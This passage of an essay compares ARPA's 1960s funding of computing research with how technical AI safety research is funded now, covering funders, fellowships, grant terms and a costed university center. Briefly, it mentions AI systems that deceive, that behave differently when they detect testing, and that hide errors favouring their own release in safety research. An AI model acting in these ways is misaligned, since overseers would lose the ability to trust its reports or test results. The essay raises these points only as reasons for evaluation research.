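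Azoulay and colleagues also doubt that a much larger program would work as well, because it would have to include less exceptional scientists and there are only so many eminent reviewers. The study supports one of the main ideas behind IPTO's contracts, that very able researchers do more important work when they can change their plans and keep their funding after a failure, but it does not show that this is true of average researchers.

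### Does it help to know the people you fund?

IPTO's directors often funded people they knew, which could have reflected good judgment or favoritism. *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation* (Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy, 2025) tries to distinguish the two in more recent DARPA funding. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its results may change.

Researchers used freedom-of-information requests to obtain DARPA's payments from 2012 to 2019, then looked up where each program manager had worked or studied. Organizations with a tie to the manager received 28 percent more money a year, on average, than those without one. They also applied for more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often, even after accounting for each organization's earlier patents and DARPA funding. This suggests that the extra money wasn't only favoritism, which should have led to worse work, or at least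 no better.

Projects that organizations had begun before they had a tie to a manager did no better than average. This suggests that the later projects did better because the managers knew what their former colleagues could do in a particular field, not simply because the managers came from good companies. The advantage was clearest for privately held companies, about which outsiders usually know least.

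But the extra money could have paid for some of the extra patents. DARPA may also hire managers from organizations that lead the field it wants to fund, and those organizations might have done well whoever chose them. The study matched patents to projects by industry, so some of the patents may have had nothing to do with DARPA's money.

Among DARPA's 20 largest recipients, however, which got around half of the agency's money, a tie to the manager was not associated with better patent results. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore have some evidence that personal knowledge helps a manager find good small companies, but not that it justifies giving more to the biggest ones. IPTO's choice of BBN, then a fairly small firm, resembles the choices that the evidence supports. These findings do not measure what DARPA lost by overlooking people whom no manager knew.

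### Managers as brokers

A manager who knows many researchers can also introduce them to each other. In *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Fuchs says she thinks outsiders have missed this part of how DARPA works. She drew on more than fifty interviews, mainly about how one DARPA office supported four semiconductor technologies.

Before 2001, DARPA's managers gathered leading scientists, mostly from universities, to discuss new directions. They looked for ideas that several people shared without knowing it, gave each of those people a little money, and required them to attend workshops together. DARPA's support then helped persuade companies and other agencies that an idea was worth funding. Under Tether, the managers still worked as brokers but more often connected established companies with professors and start-ups.

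Lawrence Roberts had worked in a similar way when he planned the ARPANET. Fuchs's account suggests that this skill can continue under stricter management, though people who took part in such meetings cannot easily know what they would have done without them. Azoulay and colleagues report a study of MIT researchers that gives some independent support. It found that DARPA funding was more likely than funding from other agencies to lead to new collaborations.

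Michael Piore and two colleagues also studied MIT, in a chapter of Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham's *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (2019). They interviewed 22 professors and compared the university's outside research awards from 1997 to 2008.

| | DARPA | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Awards | 519 | 2,988 |
| Total funding | $1.09 billion | $1.67 billion |
| Awards that led to a patent | 12.9% | 3.0% |
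| Funding per patent | $7.1 million | $6.5 million |
| Start-up companies | 20 | 20 |
| Funding per start-up | $54.5 million | $83.6 million |

Piore and colleagues write that DARPA did better than the other agencies on every measure they used. A larger share of its awards led to patents, but its average award was nearly four times as large as NSF's, and NSF spent slightly less per patent. DARPA does look better on start-ups, although twenty companies from one university are too few to prove much.

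In interviews, professors said they enjoyed working with DARPA's managers, who introduced them to people in other fields and discussed the research with them. DARPA often set targets that researchers could hardly meet and, when they failed, discussed with them whether the target had been right. The professors found NSF dull. Several said they asked it to pay for research they had already started, then used the money to begin something new.

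But NSF's money was more secure than DARPA's. DARPA could end a contract in the middle of a student's doctorate, and some professors had learned not to depend on it. Carnegie's students had not faced that risk in the 1960s. Most of the professors had worked with DARPA, so they might have liked it more than people it had never funded.

The interviews also suggest that peer review need not be so cautious. NSF's managers could depart from the reviewers' ranking if they explained why, and they had more freedom to do so than most professors realized. One professor who had served on NSF panels said that he and his colleagues were able to pick riskier research if NSF told them to. If he was right, a funder could get some of the benefits of IPTO's boldness without letting one person make every decision.

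### Which parts remain untested?

None of these studies tests IPTO's whole method, which combined an official's personal choice with long-term freedom for researchers. ARPA-E lets an official choose projects but keeps them short, while Hughes gives scientists long-term freedom but uses a panel to select them. Combining the two could work better or worse than either alone. For instance, a bad choice could waste money for longer if there are no milestones to expose it.

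Whether this way of funding can create a new field is also largely untested. Hughes appoints scientists who already have university posts in established subjects, while IPTO helped create the posts and the subject. One result about training is suggestive. The 73 Hughes investigators trained 83 future winners of the early-career prizes, while the 393 scientists in the comparison group trained 90. But Azoulay and colleagues give this little weight, since the best students may have sought out Hughes laboratories. ARPA's materials laboratories are a closer parallel to IPTO's centers, but there is no comparable group of universities that ARPA turned down at random.

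DARPA has also made itself hard to evaluate. It refused to give Piore and colleagues the data they needed even to list its projects, arguing that its work should be judged by its contribution to the military. Patents and citations do miss much of what DARPA is for, but the agency could have released a list of projects without agreeing that patents measure their success.

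## How is technical AI safety research funded now?

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. Like computing in 1962, it is a young field that depends on a few funders. AI companies employ many of its researchers. Outside the companies, the largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization whose largest grants go to independent nonprofits. University researchers mostly receive smaller awards for particular projects.

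### The AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams, whose members can work with the newest models and with more computing power than a university could buy. The companies do not publish separate budgets for this research, so their spending is hard to compare with that of other funders.

A company can also withdraw its support quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders left.

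The companies also pay for some outside research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors contributed to the AI Safety Fund. An independent organization, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund until 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, then took over and will spend the remaining money on narrow projects, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

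The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may be a larger source. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a list of funders that relies partly on estimates, projects that the foundation will give $250 million in 2026 after giving nothing in 2025. But the foundation's AI program also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of the money would go to technical safety.

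### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of this money pays for training and other support rather than research.

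Coefficient Giving's largest safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 and led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments to find stronger reasons for trusting advanced AI systems, or evidence that they are hard to make safe. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well the group hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution can also pass a small part of the money on to other researchers. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

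Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even when they might be working against their users, is receiving more than $70 million over two years. That is at least $35 million a year, about twice the roughly $15 million a year in today's prices that Carnegie received from ARPA in the late 1960s.

Coefficient Giving has simplified its approvals. A typical grant needs the support of the staff member who investigated it and one other person. IPTO's awards also needed two approvals. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman about starting an institute, the organization approved $10 million to help him do it.

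Its staff published a recruiting post in May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that describes three ways grants begin. Some begin with a proposal from outside, some renew or enlarge an earlier grant, and others begin when the staff notice a gap and look for someone to start an organization to fill it. The staff have been moving toward the third because they expect powerful AI soon and have not received good applications for much of the work they want done.

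Recruiting founders takes much more staff time than answering applications. The post estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, possibly more than $100 million. Lawrence Roberts wanted his program managers to control a similar amount, $10 million, which would be worth around $80 million now.

The people who choose the grants may be less similar. IPTO's early directors had already done computing research, whereas a manager at Coefficient Giving commented on the post that its general grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university. Technical grants may be an exception. Jake Mendel, one of the two people who recommended Redwood's grant, had been a research scientist at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

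One commenter doubted that a shortage of grantmakers was holding up the money. He had made grants for another fund after a month or two of investigation, and he named five organizations that could each use another $10 million. The manager replied that some groups wanted other donors, some could not use more money well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and some were waiting for staff to review them. The last reason supports the claim of a shortage, but the second is a judgment about quality that more staff might not change.

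### Giving individuals a budget

Manifund, a small nonprofit, gives selected people, whom it calls regrantors, a budget and lets them award grants on their own judgment. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) says that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Many of the best regrantors have worked at AI companies. Regrantors award grants in addition to their usual jobs, whereas ARPA's program managers worked full-time for the agency.

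Manifund's favorite example is $143,000 in grants made in 2023 that helped start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. Manifund calculates that if the grants had been shares in a company, they would now be worth $7.6 million. Because that figure depends on how much money Resolution raised, it shows that Manifund's regrantors found people whom a much larger funder later wanted to support, but doesn't measure the value of the research.

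### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, started the Alignment Project in July 2025. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make systems do what people intend. Several governments, companies and foundations fund the project, including OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million.

According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7 percent of all applications. The grants total £27 million, an average of £450,000 each.

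Many of the researchers come from outside AI safety:

- **Economists.** Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues study how rules and incentives affect behavior. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember. A designer can make a system forget something deliberately, which may offer ways of influencing it that would not work on a person.
- **Physicists.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford want to make training more predictable. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, but many different settings can perform well, and it is hard to know which one the process will reach. Their method should reach each kind of solution with a known probability, and they will test whether this helps them steer training toward safer ones.
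- **Computer scientists.** LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses in ordinary language and another checks them.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Bengio is also on the project's advisory board. The advisers guide the project's research focus. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest when it assesses applications, but in a field this small, a funder will have trouble finding expert advisers who never apply for its money.

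UK AISI selects projects much more formally than IPTO did. Its *How to apply* (2025) lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability. A shortlisted applicant spends about four weeks improving the proposal with an AISI researcher, who takes no part in the final assessment. An independent panel reviews the proposal, and a selection board decides. Proposals need clear objectives, methods and expected results, and the letter that won Carnegie its first ARPA money would not have met that requirement.

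The terms in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) are also strict. Projects should last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 if AISI pays for them directly. The funders normally pay each month for work already done, after receiving a milestone report. The money can cover salaries but not training or equipment that will mainly be useful after the project ends. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the funders end the agreement. ARPA, in contrast, kept funding Edward Feigenbaum when he left Berkeley for Stanford.

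UK AISI originally promised a second round for the summer of 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar program is unlikely that year, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. So a professor with a one-year award from the first round cannot count on the same program to renew it.

### Other public and academic funders

Britain's ARIA contributes to the Alignment Project and has its own £59 million program, Safeguarded AI. The program began as an attempt to use mathematical models and proofs to limit what an AI system could do. A program director designed it and chooses the work it funds, as at DARPA.

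Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, mainly funds academic research. The *AI safety funder bulletin* records $10 million for 27 safety grants in 2025, an average of about $370,000. Ohio State's *Event Recap* (2026) lists 2026 awards of $300,000 to $1 million for research on finding and changing deceptive behavior inside language models.

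American government agencies have a smaller role in this field than they had in early computing. NSF has run a $20 million program on the safety of systems that learn, with support from Open Philanthropy, and DARPA pays for research on making military AI reliable and secure. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) proposed a consortium of companies and universities led by the two agencies, and a fellowship program costing about $40 million a year. Some fellows would be researchers on fixed terms who award small, fast grants, an arrangement close to ARPA's use of program managers.

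### Is there a university center?

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley probably comes closest. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded it in 2016, and Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.6 million to start. Another Berkeley group, the InterACT Lab, studies how AI systems interact with people. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a $775,000 grant for the lab. At Ohio State, three professors share a $500,000 Schmidt Sciences award for AI safety research.

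These sums can pay for good research, but they are small compared with IPTO's support for a university. Even if InterACT spent its whole grant in one year, it would have only about a twentieth of what Carnegie received annually, adjusted for inflation. Awards of that size now go to nonprofits. Besides Resolution and Redwood, the research nonprofit FAR.AI obtained more than $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

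The table compares the main arrangements with IPTO's. Some funders give money to others, so adding the amounts together would count some money twice.

| Funder | Total | Typical award | Who decides | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPTO in the 1960s | $15 million in 1965 | Large contracts for several years, often renewed | The head of the office and ARPA's director | A group, which divides the money itself |
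| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Varies widely; over $70 million for two years at Redwood | The grant's investigator and usually one other person | Mainly organizations in its largest awards; also projects and training |
| UK AISI's Alignment Project | £27 million in one round | £50,000 to £1 million for 6 to 24 months | A selection board, after expert review | A project with milestones |
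| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Varies | A program director | Projects within one research program |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million in 2025 | About $370,000 on average | The foundation, after a call for proposals | Mostly academic projects |
| Manifund's regranting | $2 million in 2025 | From a few thousand dollars to a few hundred thousand | One regrantor | People and new organizations |

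### Training new researchers

Much of the field's training takes place in short fellowships outside universities. MATS, one of the best known, pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for about three months. It also gives each fellow housing, a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing. More than 80 percent of fellows then receive an extension of 6 to 12 months, according to a MATS announcement (2026). Even an extended fellowship is much shorter than a doctorate, which ARPA's contracts often supported from beginning to end.

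About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026. About 600 reached the last stage, and about 120, or between 5 and 6 percent of applicants, received offers (MATS, 2026). About 63 others went on a waiting list.

MATS says that 75 percent of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. This is a high share for such a short program, but some of them would have entered the field anyway, because MATS chooses people who already want to do this work and many arrive with relevant skills.

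### Too few mentors?

A common complaint in 2026 is that these programs reject capable people because there are too few researchers to supervise them. *Industrializing a small field* (2026), an essay about recruiting for AI safety, cites Boyd Kane's version of this argument. Kane proposes prizes for answering published research questions, so that people could contribute without being admitted to a program. But experienced researchers would still have to check the answers, and entrants would have to support themselves while they worked.

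The selection data partly support the complaint. In three earlier groups, application data explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the fellows. A coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did. MATS could therefore easily be rejecting people who would have done as well as those it accepts. However, mentors rated only the fellows who were admitted, so the ratings cannot show how the weakest applicants would have performed.

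It is less certain that willing mentors are scarce. MATS's *Summer 2025* records applications from 115 prospective mentors, but only 57 took part. Some may have withdrawn or lacked the necessary experience. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Giving each mentor two fellows would have created 80 more places, but many mentors have full-time research jobs and might not have had time.

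The field also has plenty of training programs. Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that support people entering AI safety, count more than 20 research fellowships and expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to take part in 2026. They think the field has a greater need for generalists who can run organizations and programs. If they are right, more fellowships would produce more junior researchers without providing enough places for them to work.

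### Waiting for applications

*Industrializing a small field* also criticizes funders for waiting for applications when they should be recruiting senior academics. Its example is Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, cryptographers who studied how to deter cheating by people who do not want to get caught. Researchers now use their ideas to work on checking whether AI developers are keeping agreements. The essay found no public sign that a safety funder had offered the two money to continue. It urges funders to visit whole computer science groups, offer them grants, and persuade them to change their focus.

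The example is weak evidence, since funders do not announce every conversation, and the Alignment Project does support other cryptographers. MATS also says that Coefficient Giving's technical staff pitch neglected subjects to possible recipients. But in its best-documented recruiting, Coefficient Giving has sought people to start new institutes and nonprofits, which is different from persuading an established university group to change direction.

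More active recruiting could also make it harder for unknown researchers to get money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that staff closed one of their calls for proposals to free up time for finding founders, though they would have preferred to do both.

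## Which features could a technical safety field reuse?

AI safety could reuse most of IPTO's features. Long-term funding for university groups, support for students and regular meetings would need only modest changes. Letting one expert choose the projects and, later, their own successor is riskier, because a safety funder will find it harder than IPTO did to tell whether the research worked.

Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) looks for lessons in other young fields and concludes that the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centers, often work. Its most detailed case is bioethics. Funders spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s, less than ARPA gave Project MAC. One of the two main centers had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within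 three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 percent of medical schools did by 1984.

Muehlhauser thought these funders had also been lucky. Doctors had neglected bioethics, so courts and government commissions turned to bioethicists when they needed experts. AI companies have not neglected safety in the same way. He also chose his cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk and had good sources, so the cases cannot show how often such efforts succeed.

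Gilliam warns against treating ARPA as a single model. For any period, he asks how much oversight the agency had, whether ideas came from office directors or program managers, and how soon projects had to produce results. A funder that copies one of IPTO's practices should ask the same questions, because that practice may have worked only alongside others.

### An expert with money to award

IPTO's directors could start projects themselves, but the National Research Council says they usually built the program's direction from researchers' ideas rather than imposing their own plans. The closest equivalent in AI safety would be a respected researcher who joins a funder for two or three years, controls a large budget and spends much of the time visiting university groups.

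*Industrializing a small field* uses the example of the Second World War to argue for active recruiting. Vannevar Bush got money and authority from President Roosevelt, then recruited a few senior figures, including the presidents of MIT and Harvard, who brought in other scientists.

But the strongest objection to copying IPTO's directors is that when one official controls a subject, one bad judgment can hold up the whole field. In a case from the essay's history, British scientists worked out that an atomic bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium. Their report went to the official who chaired the uranium committee in Washington, but he locked it away without telling anyone. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly to the United States and press people to act. So a field that copies IPTO needs an official who understands the research, and researchers need somewhere else to apply if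 that official turns them down.

### Should funders publish their criteria?

Safety funders already rely heavily on personal judgment, and some people think they rely on it too much. These critics include rejected applicants, most of whose proposals were for AI policy work. They complain that rejection letters rarely explain how the funder weighed an organization's strengths and weaknesses, so applicants cannot tell what to improve. They also say that many grantmakers have spent their careers in a small circle of organizations and may favor the kind of work they know. They propose a written scoring guide that applicants could read in advance. Grantmakers could override the score but would have to explain why.

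Grantmakers reply that the scores would be guesses, because nobody can calculate how much a paper on the inner workings of language models reduces the chance of a disaster. They also say applicants would tailor their proposals to whatever the guide counted. The critics answer that a funder can add criteria for quality, and that even a rough estimate makes weak reasoning easier to spot.

IPTO's history gives some support to both sides. Carnegie's first proposal would have done badly under almost any scoring guide. But Robert Taylor could judge a time-sharing system by using it, whereas a safety grantmaker may wait years for such clear feedback, which makes a written record more valuable. Before making a grant, a funder could record what it expects the group to learn in two years and how confident it is, then later publish how the results compared. An expert would still make the decision, and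 over time the record would show which experts judge well. A detailed scoring guide would suit policy work better than research, since a funder can count the meetings held and laws drafted.

### Long funding for a few centers

Block funding let the groups at Carnegie and Utah change direction. A safety funder using this model would give a university group five to eight years of money for a broad purpose and let the group's leader divide it. The university would need to provide permanent posts, because a group without them depends on its next contract, as Douglas Engelbart's laboratory did.

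The main objection is that AI changes too quickly for anyone to choose the right groups eight years ahead. Rolling three-year funding like Carnegie's would partly address this. A funder could stop adding years to a disappointing center, and the students would still have time to finish or move. But the Howard Hughes results suggest that the funder would have to be patient.

### What would Project MAC cost today?

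The consumer price index gives a rough value in 2026 dollars for the $25 million that Project MAC received between 1963 and 1970. *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U), 1960-2000* lists average values of 30.6 for 1963 and 38.8 for 1970. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) lists 337.511 for October 2026. A dollar from 1963 was therefore worth about $11.03 in October 2026, and a dollar from 1970 about $8.70.

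Project MAC's spending in each year is unclear. If it spent $3.125 million in each of the eight years, converting each year's amount separately gives a total of about $252 million, or $31.5 million a year. The total would be $276 million if it had spent all the money in 1963 and $217 million if it had spent it all in 1970.

Here is one way a university center could spend $31.5 million a year.

| Item | Assumed cost | Total per year |
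|---|---|---|
| 60 doctoral students | $125,000 each | $7.5 million |
| 40 professors, researchers and engineers | $300,000 each, with benefits and overhead | $12 million |
| Computing for those 100 people | $96,000 each | $9.6 million |
| Visitors, meetings and other costs | The remainder | $2.4 million |

The figure for students is based on costs at MIT. In fiscal 2025, MIT paid a research assistant $4,341 a month and charged $30,995 a term in tuition, of which the professor's grant covered 45 percent. One student therefore cost a grant about $80,000 a year, or up to $127,000 if MIT's full overhead rate of 59 percent applied to both the pay and the tuition.

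A fellowship, which does not tie the student to one professor's grant, costs about as much. For 2026–27, MIT set the doctoral fellowship stipend at $52,764 and student health insurance at $5,148. MIT does not subsidize fellows' tuition, so adding two terms of tuition at the 2025 price brings the total to about $120,000.

The computing figure is four times the $24,000 that MATS gives each fellow for about three months. It would pay for many experiments on existing models, but not for training a new model to rival the AI companies' best. The staff figure is a guess at what a university might pay. If the center had to pay $1 million a person to compete with those companies for staff, 40 people would cost $40 million, more than its budget.

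Over eight years the center would pay for 480 student-years, enough for about 80 doctorates at six years each. The cost would be about 3 percent of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. So the money exists, but it would be harder to find a university with the right leader and enough professors to supervise 60 students.

The university would also have to pay its share. MIT covers the other 55 percent of a research assistant's tuition, about $34,000 a year per student, or about $2 million a year if all 60 students were research assistants. MIT's central budget is under strain. A vice chancellor wrote in *Re* (2026), a letter to the student newspaper The Tech, that the tax on MIT's endowment had just risen from 1.4 to 8 percent. According to MIT's *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy FAQ*, the subsidy will continue without charging more to professors' grants, but MIT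 cut its central contribution by 4 percent for fiscal 2026. A funder would be wise to get the university's commitment in writing before the center opened.

### Shared machines and access to models

Safety researchers need expensive computing power, as ARPA's researchers did, but they also need access to the most capable models, which companies own. Anyone can pay to send questions to such a model and read its answers. Studying how the model reaches those answers requires access to the numbers inside it, and testing a new training method requires permission to change them.

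The kind of access a grant provides matters. Engelbart lost his first year with ARPA because he had only a remote connection to a computer. A safety researcher whose grant pays only for queries to a company's model could be in a similar position. Models with published weights are more useful for this research, but they may lack the abilities that make the newest models worrying.

DARPA's MOSIS service had chips made from designs that researchers sent in. A safety service could similarly accept experiments in a standard form, run them on companies' models and return the results. It would need an independent operator, a right for researchers to publish, and a rule that companies could not withdraw access because they disliked a finding.

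Security is the strongest objection. A company might reasonably fear that outside access would help someone steal its model, and a researcher studying dangerous abilities could reveal how to use them. Running the experiments on the company's own computers would reduce the first risk. The service could address the second by delaying publication of a few results, but someone outside the company would need to decide which ones.

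### Meetings for investigators and students

IPTO's annual meetings and its conference for students would be easy and cheap to copy. AI safety already has many conferences and online discussions, so a new meeting would help most if attendees had to build something together, as ARPA's researchers did with the ARPANET. Safety groups could agree on a shared set of tests or a standard way to report a model's failures.

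People would have to describe failed experiments, which company employees may not be free to do. The students' meeting might be more open, though students who hope for company jobs also have reason to be careful.

Such meetings can also come to exclude outsiders, which may be why ARPA's network planners were slow to use Paul Baran's work. A safety funder could reserve a third of the places for people it does not fund, including critics of its research agenda. This would cost little, but the outsiders would need enough time on the program to explain their work.

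### Support through the doctorate

The National Research Council reports that universities awarded 19 doctorates in computer science in 1966 and more than 900 in 1995. It also reports that many industry research managers consider educated students the most valuable result of university research. IPTO's long contracts gave students time to finish their degrees.

The equivalent in safety would be to promise each student five or six years of support, even if a project fails or an adviser leaves. The Alignment Project's grants and MATS fellowships are much shorter. For longer support to work, universities need professors who can supervise the research, and graduates need jobs in which they can continue it. Without enough supervisors, a large group of students would learn slowly and might repeat each other's mistakes.

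The strongest objection is that AI systems may soon do much of the work these students are training for. They already write research code, run experiments and look for faults in other models. OpenAI's disbanded safety team had planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research. A student who starts in 2027 and takes six years will finish in 2033. If automated research succeeds before then, the funder might have done better to spend the money on computing.

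There are two good replies. First, somebody has to decide whether an AI system's safety research is correct, and people who have never done such research will find this difficult. It is harder still if the system might itself be unsafe, because it could make mistakes that favor its own release, or hide them. Second, students contribute long before they graduate, as they did at Utah.

These replies justify training people, but they do not show that the traditional doctorate is the best way to do it. A student who spends two years writing software that an AI system could write in a week learns something, but perhaps not what the field will need. A program designed now should have students check automated research from the first year, for example by finding errors planted in it. A funder could also guarantee a student's income for the whole doctorate while reviewing the research topic every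 year, so that nobody has to predict what the field will look like in 2033.

### Chosen successors

IPTO's directors chose their own successors, which kept researchers in charge of the office until George Heilmeier broke with the custom. A safety funder could let each program head recruit an active researcher as their successor, for a term of about three years.

An office like this for technical safety would need experts willing to give up research for a while and, in many cases, a company salary. Anyone who owns shares in an AI company would also have to sell them or stay out of decisions that affect the company. IPTO's directors had conflicts of interest too, but those usually involved universities and small contractors, so less money was at stake.

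Letting each director choose a successor is probably the feature that would do the most harm if the first choice were poor. Each director would tend to pick someone with similar views, and after ten years the funder might have no one who could recognize that its agenda was mistaken. A committee could instead choose from several candidates whom the outgoing director considers qualified. If most of the committee came from outside the funder's circle, the program would keep its expertise without passing directly from one friend to another.

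### A broad mandate

Licklider's broad reading of "command and control" let IPTO support subjects with no obvious military use. A safety funder could similarly define its purpose as learning to predict and control what AI systems do. This purpose would cover work in mathematics, cryptography, economics and other fields, and a group could change its methods without asking for a new grant.

The National Research Council gives an example of why it can help to fund research that has no known practical use. Mathematicians studied one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, before anyone realized that these could be the basis of a new way to send secret messages. A funder that demanded a practical use would probably have rejected the research.

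A field with a broad mandate also has to attract people from neighboring fields. Open Philanthropy found that this went badly for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them) and molecular nanotechnology. Advocates of both sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged the scientists whose subjects were closest to theirs. Those scientists became opponents, which may have slowed both fields. Safety researchers who want help from people in machine learning or computer security should avoid dismissing those people's work.

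Researchers can claim that almost any AI work improves safety. Some of ARPA's researchers reportedly stretched the meaning of defense in the same way, but this would be riskier for a safety funder, because some of the relabeled work could make AI systems more dangerous.

### Where the comparison breaks down

People who used a time-sharing system could tell whether it worked, because they noticed when it crashed or took a minute to answer. Multics, one such system, eventually supported 1,000 users. Safety researchers, however, often have to show that something bad will not happen, and a test can easily miss the problem.

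Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses. A test of 1,000 uses would miss the problem about 90 percent of the time. Testers would need about 30,000 uses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. These figures assume that the test resembles ordinary use and that the model behaves the same when it can detect that it is being tested. A method that works on today's models may also fail on more capable ones.

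Some safety research is easier to check than the rest. One group can hide a flaw in a model and see whether another group finds it, or a mathematician can prove a theorem that others verify. A center could begin with such problems, but if it worked only on what it could easily check, it might neglect the most serious risks.

The role of companies has also changed since the 1960s, when few wanted to pay for long-term research. Today AI companies own the best models and can pay researchers far more than a university can. The National Research Council argues that public money works best when it complements private research instead of competing with it. By that standard, a university center should concentrate on work that companies have little reason to do or publish, such as independent checks of their safety claims. Some of its graduates would still leave for companies, as ARPA's researchers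 left for Xerox PARC. Those who left might do useful safety research, but they would train fewer students.

A few funders who think alike could also commit the field to the wrong ideas, much as ARPA's preferences probably worsened the neglect of neural networks. Such early choices can last a long time. In bioethics, according to Open Philanthropy, one of the first centers produced a textbook whose principles shaped how later generations of doctors learned the subject, and early laws and court decisions still have a large influence.

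Several funders with different purposes can give a project some protection. The Whirlwind computer, for example, survived the Navy's doubts because the Air Force wanted it. AI safety has several funders too, but they sometimes support the same organizations. Funders can also correct themselves. A small group of funders that supported the American conservative legal movement criticized its own strategy, changed course and then succeeded. But those funders could see they were losing, and a safety funder might get no such warning before a serious failure.

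Finally, IPTO had no reason to worry about making computers more powerful, because that was its goal. Safety research, however, can speed up the technology it is meant to control. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. The method made models more likely to follow instructions but also much easier to sell.

A funder could ask applicants how their results might make AI systems more capable, and whether companies would soon do the same work anyway. It might keep a few results private, but secrecy would make mistakes harder to find, as it did in Project AGILE. Publishing is probably still better for most safety research, because other researchers cannot check or improve a method they have never seen.
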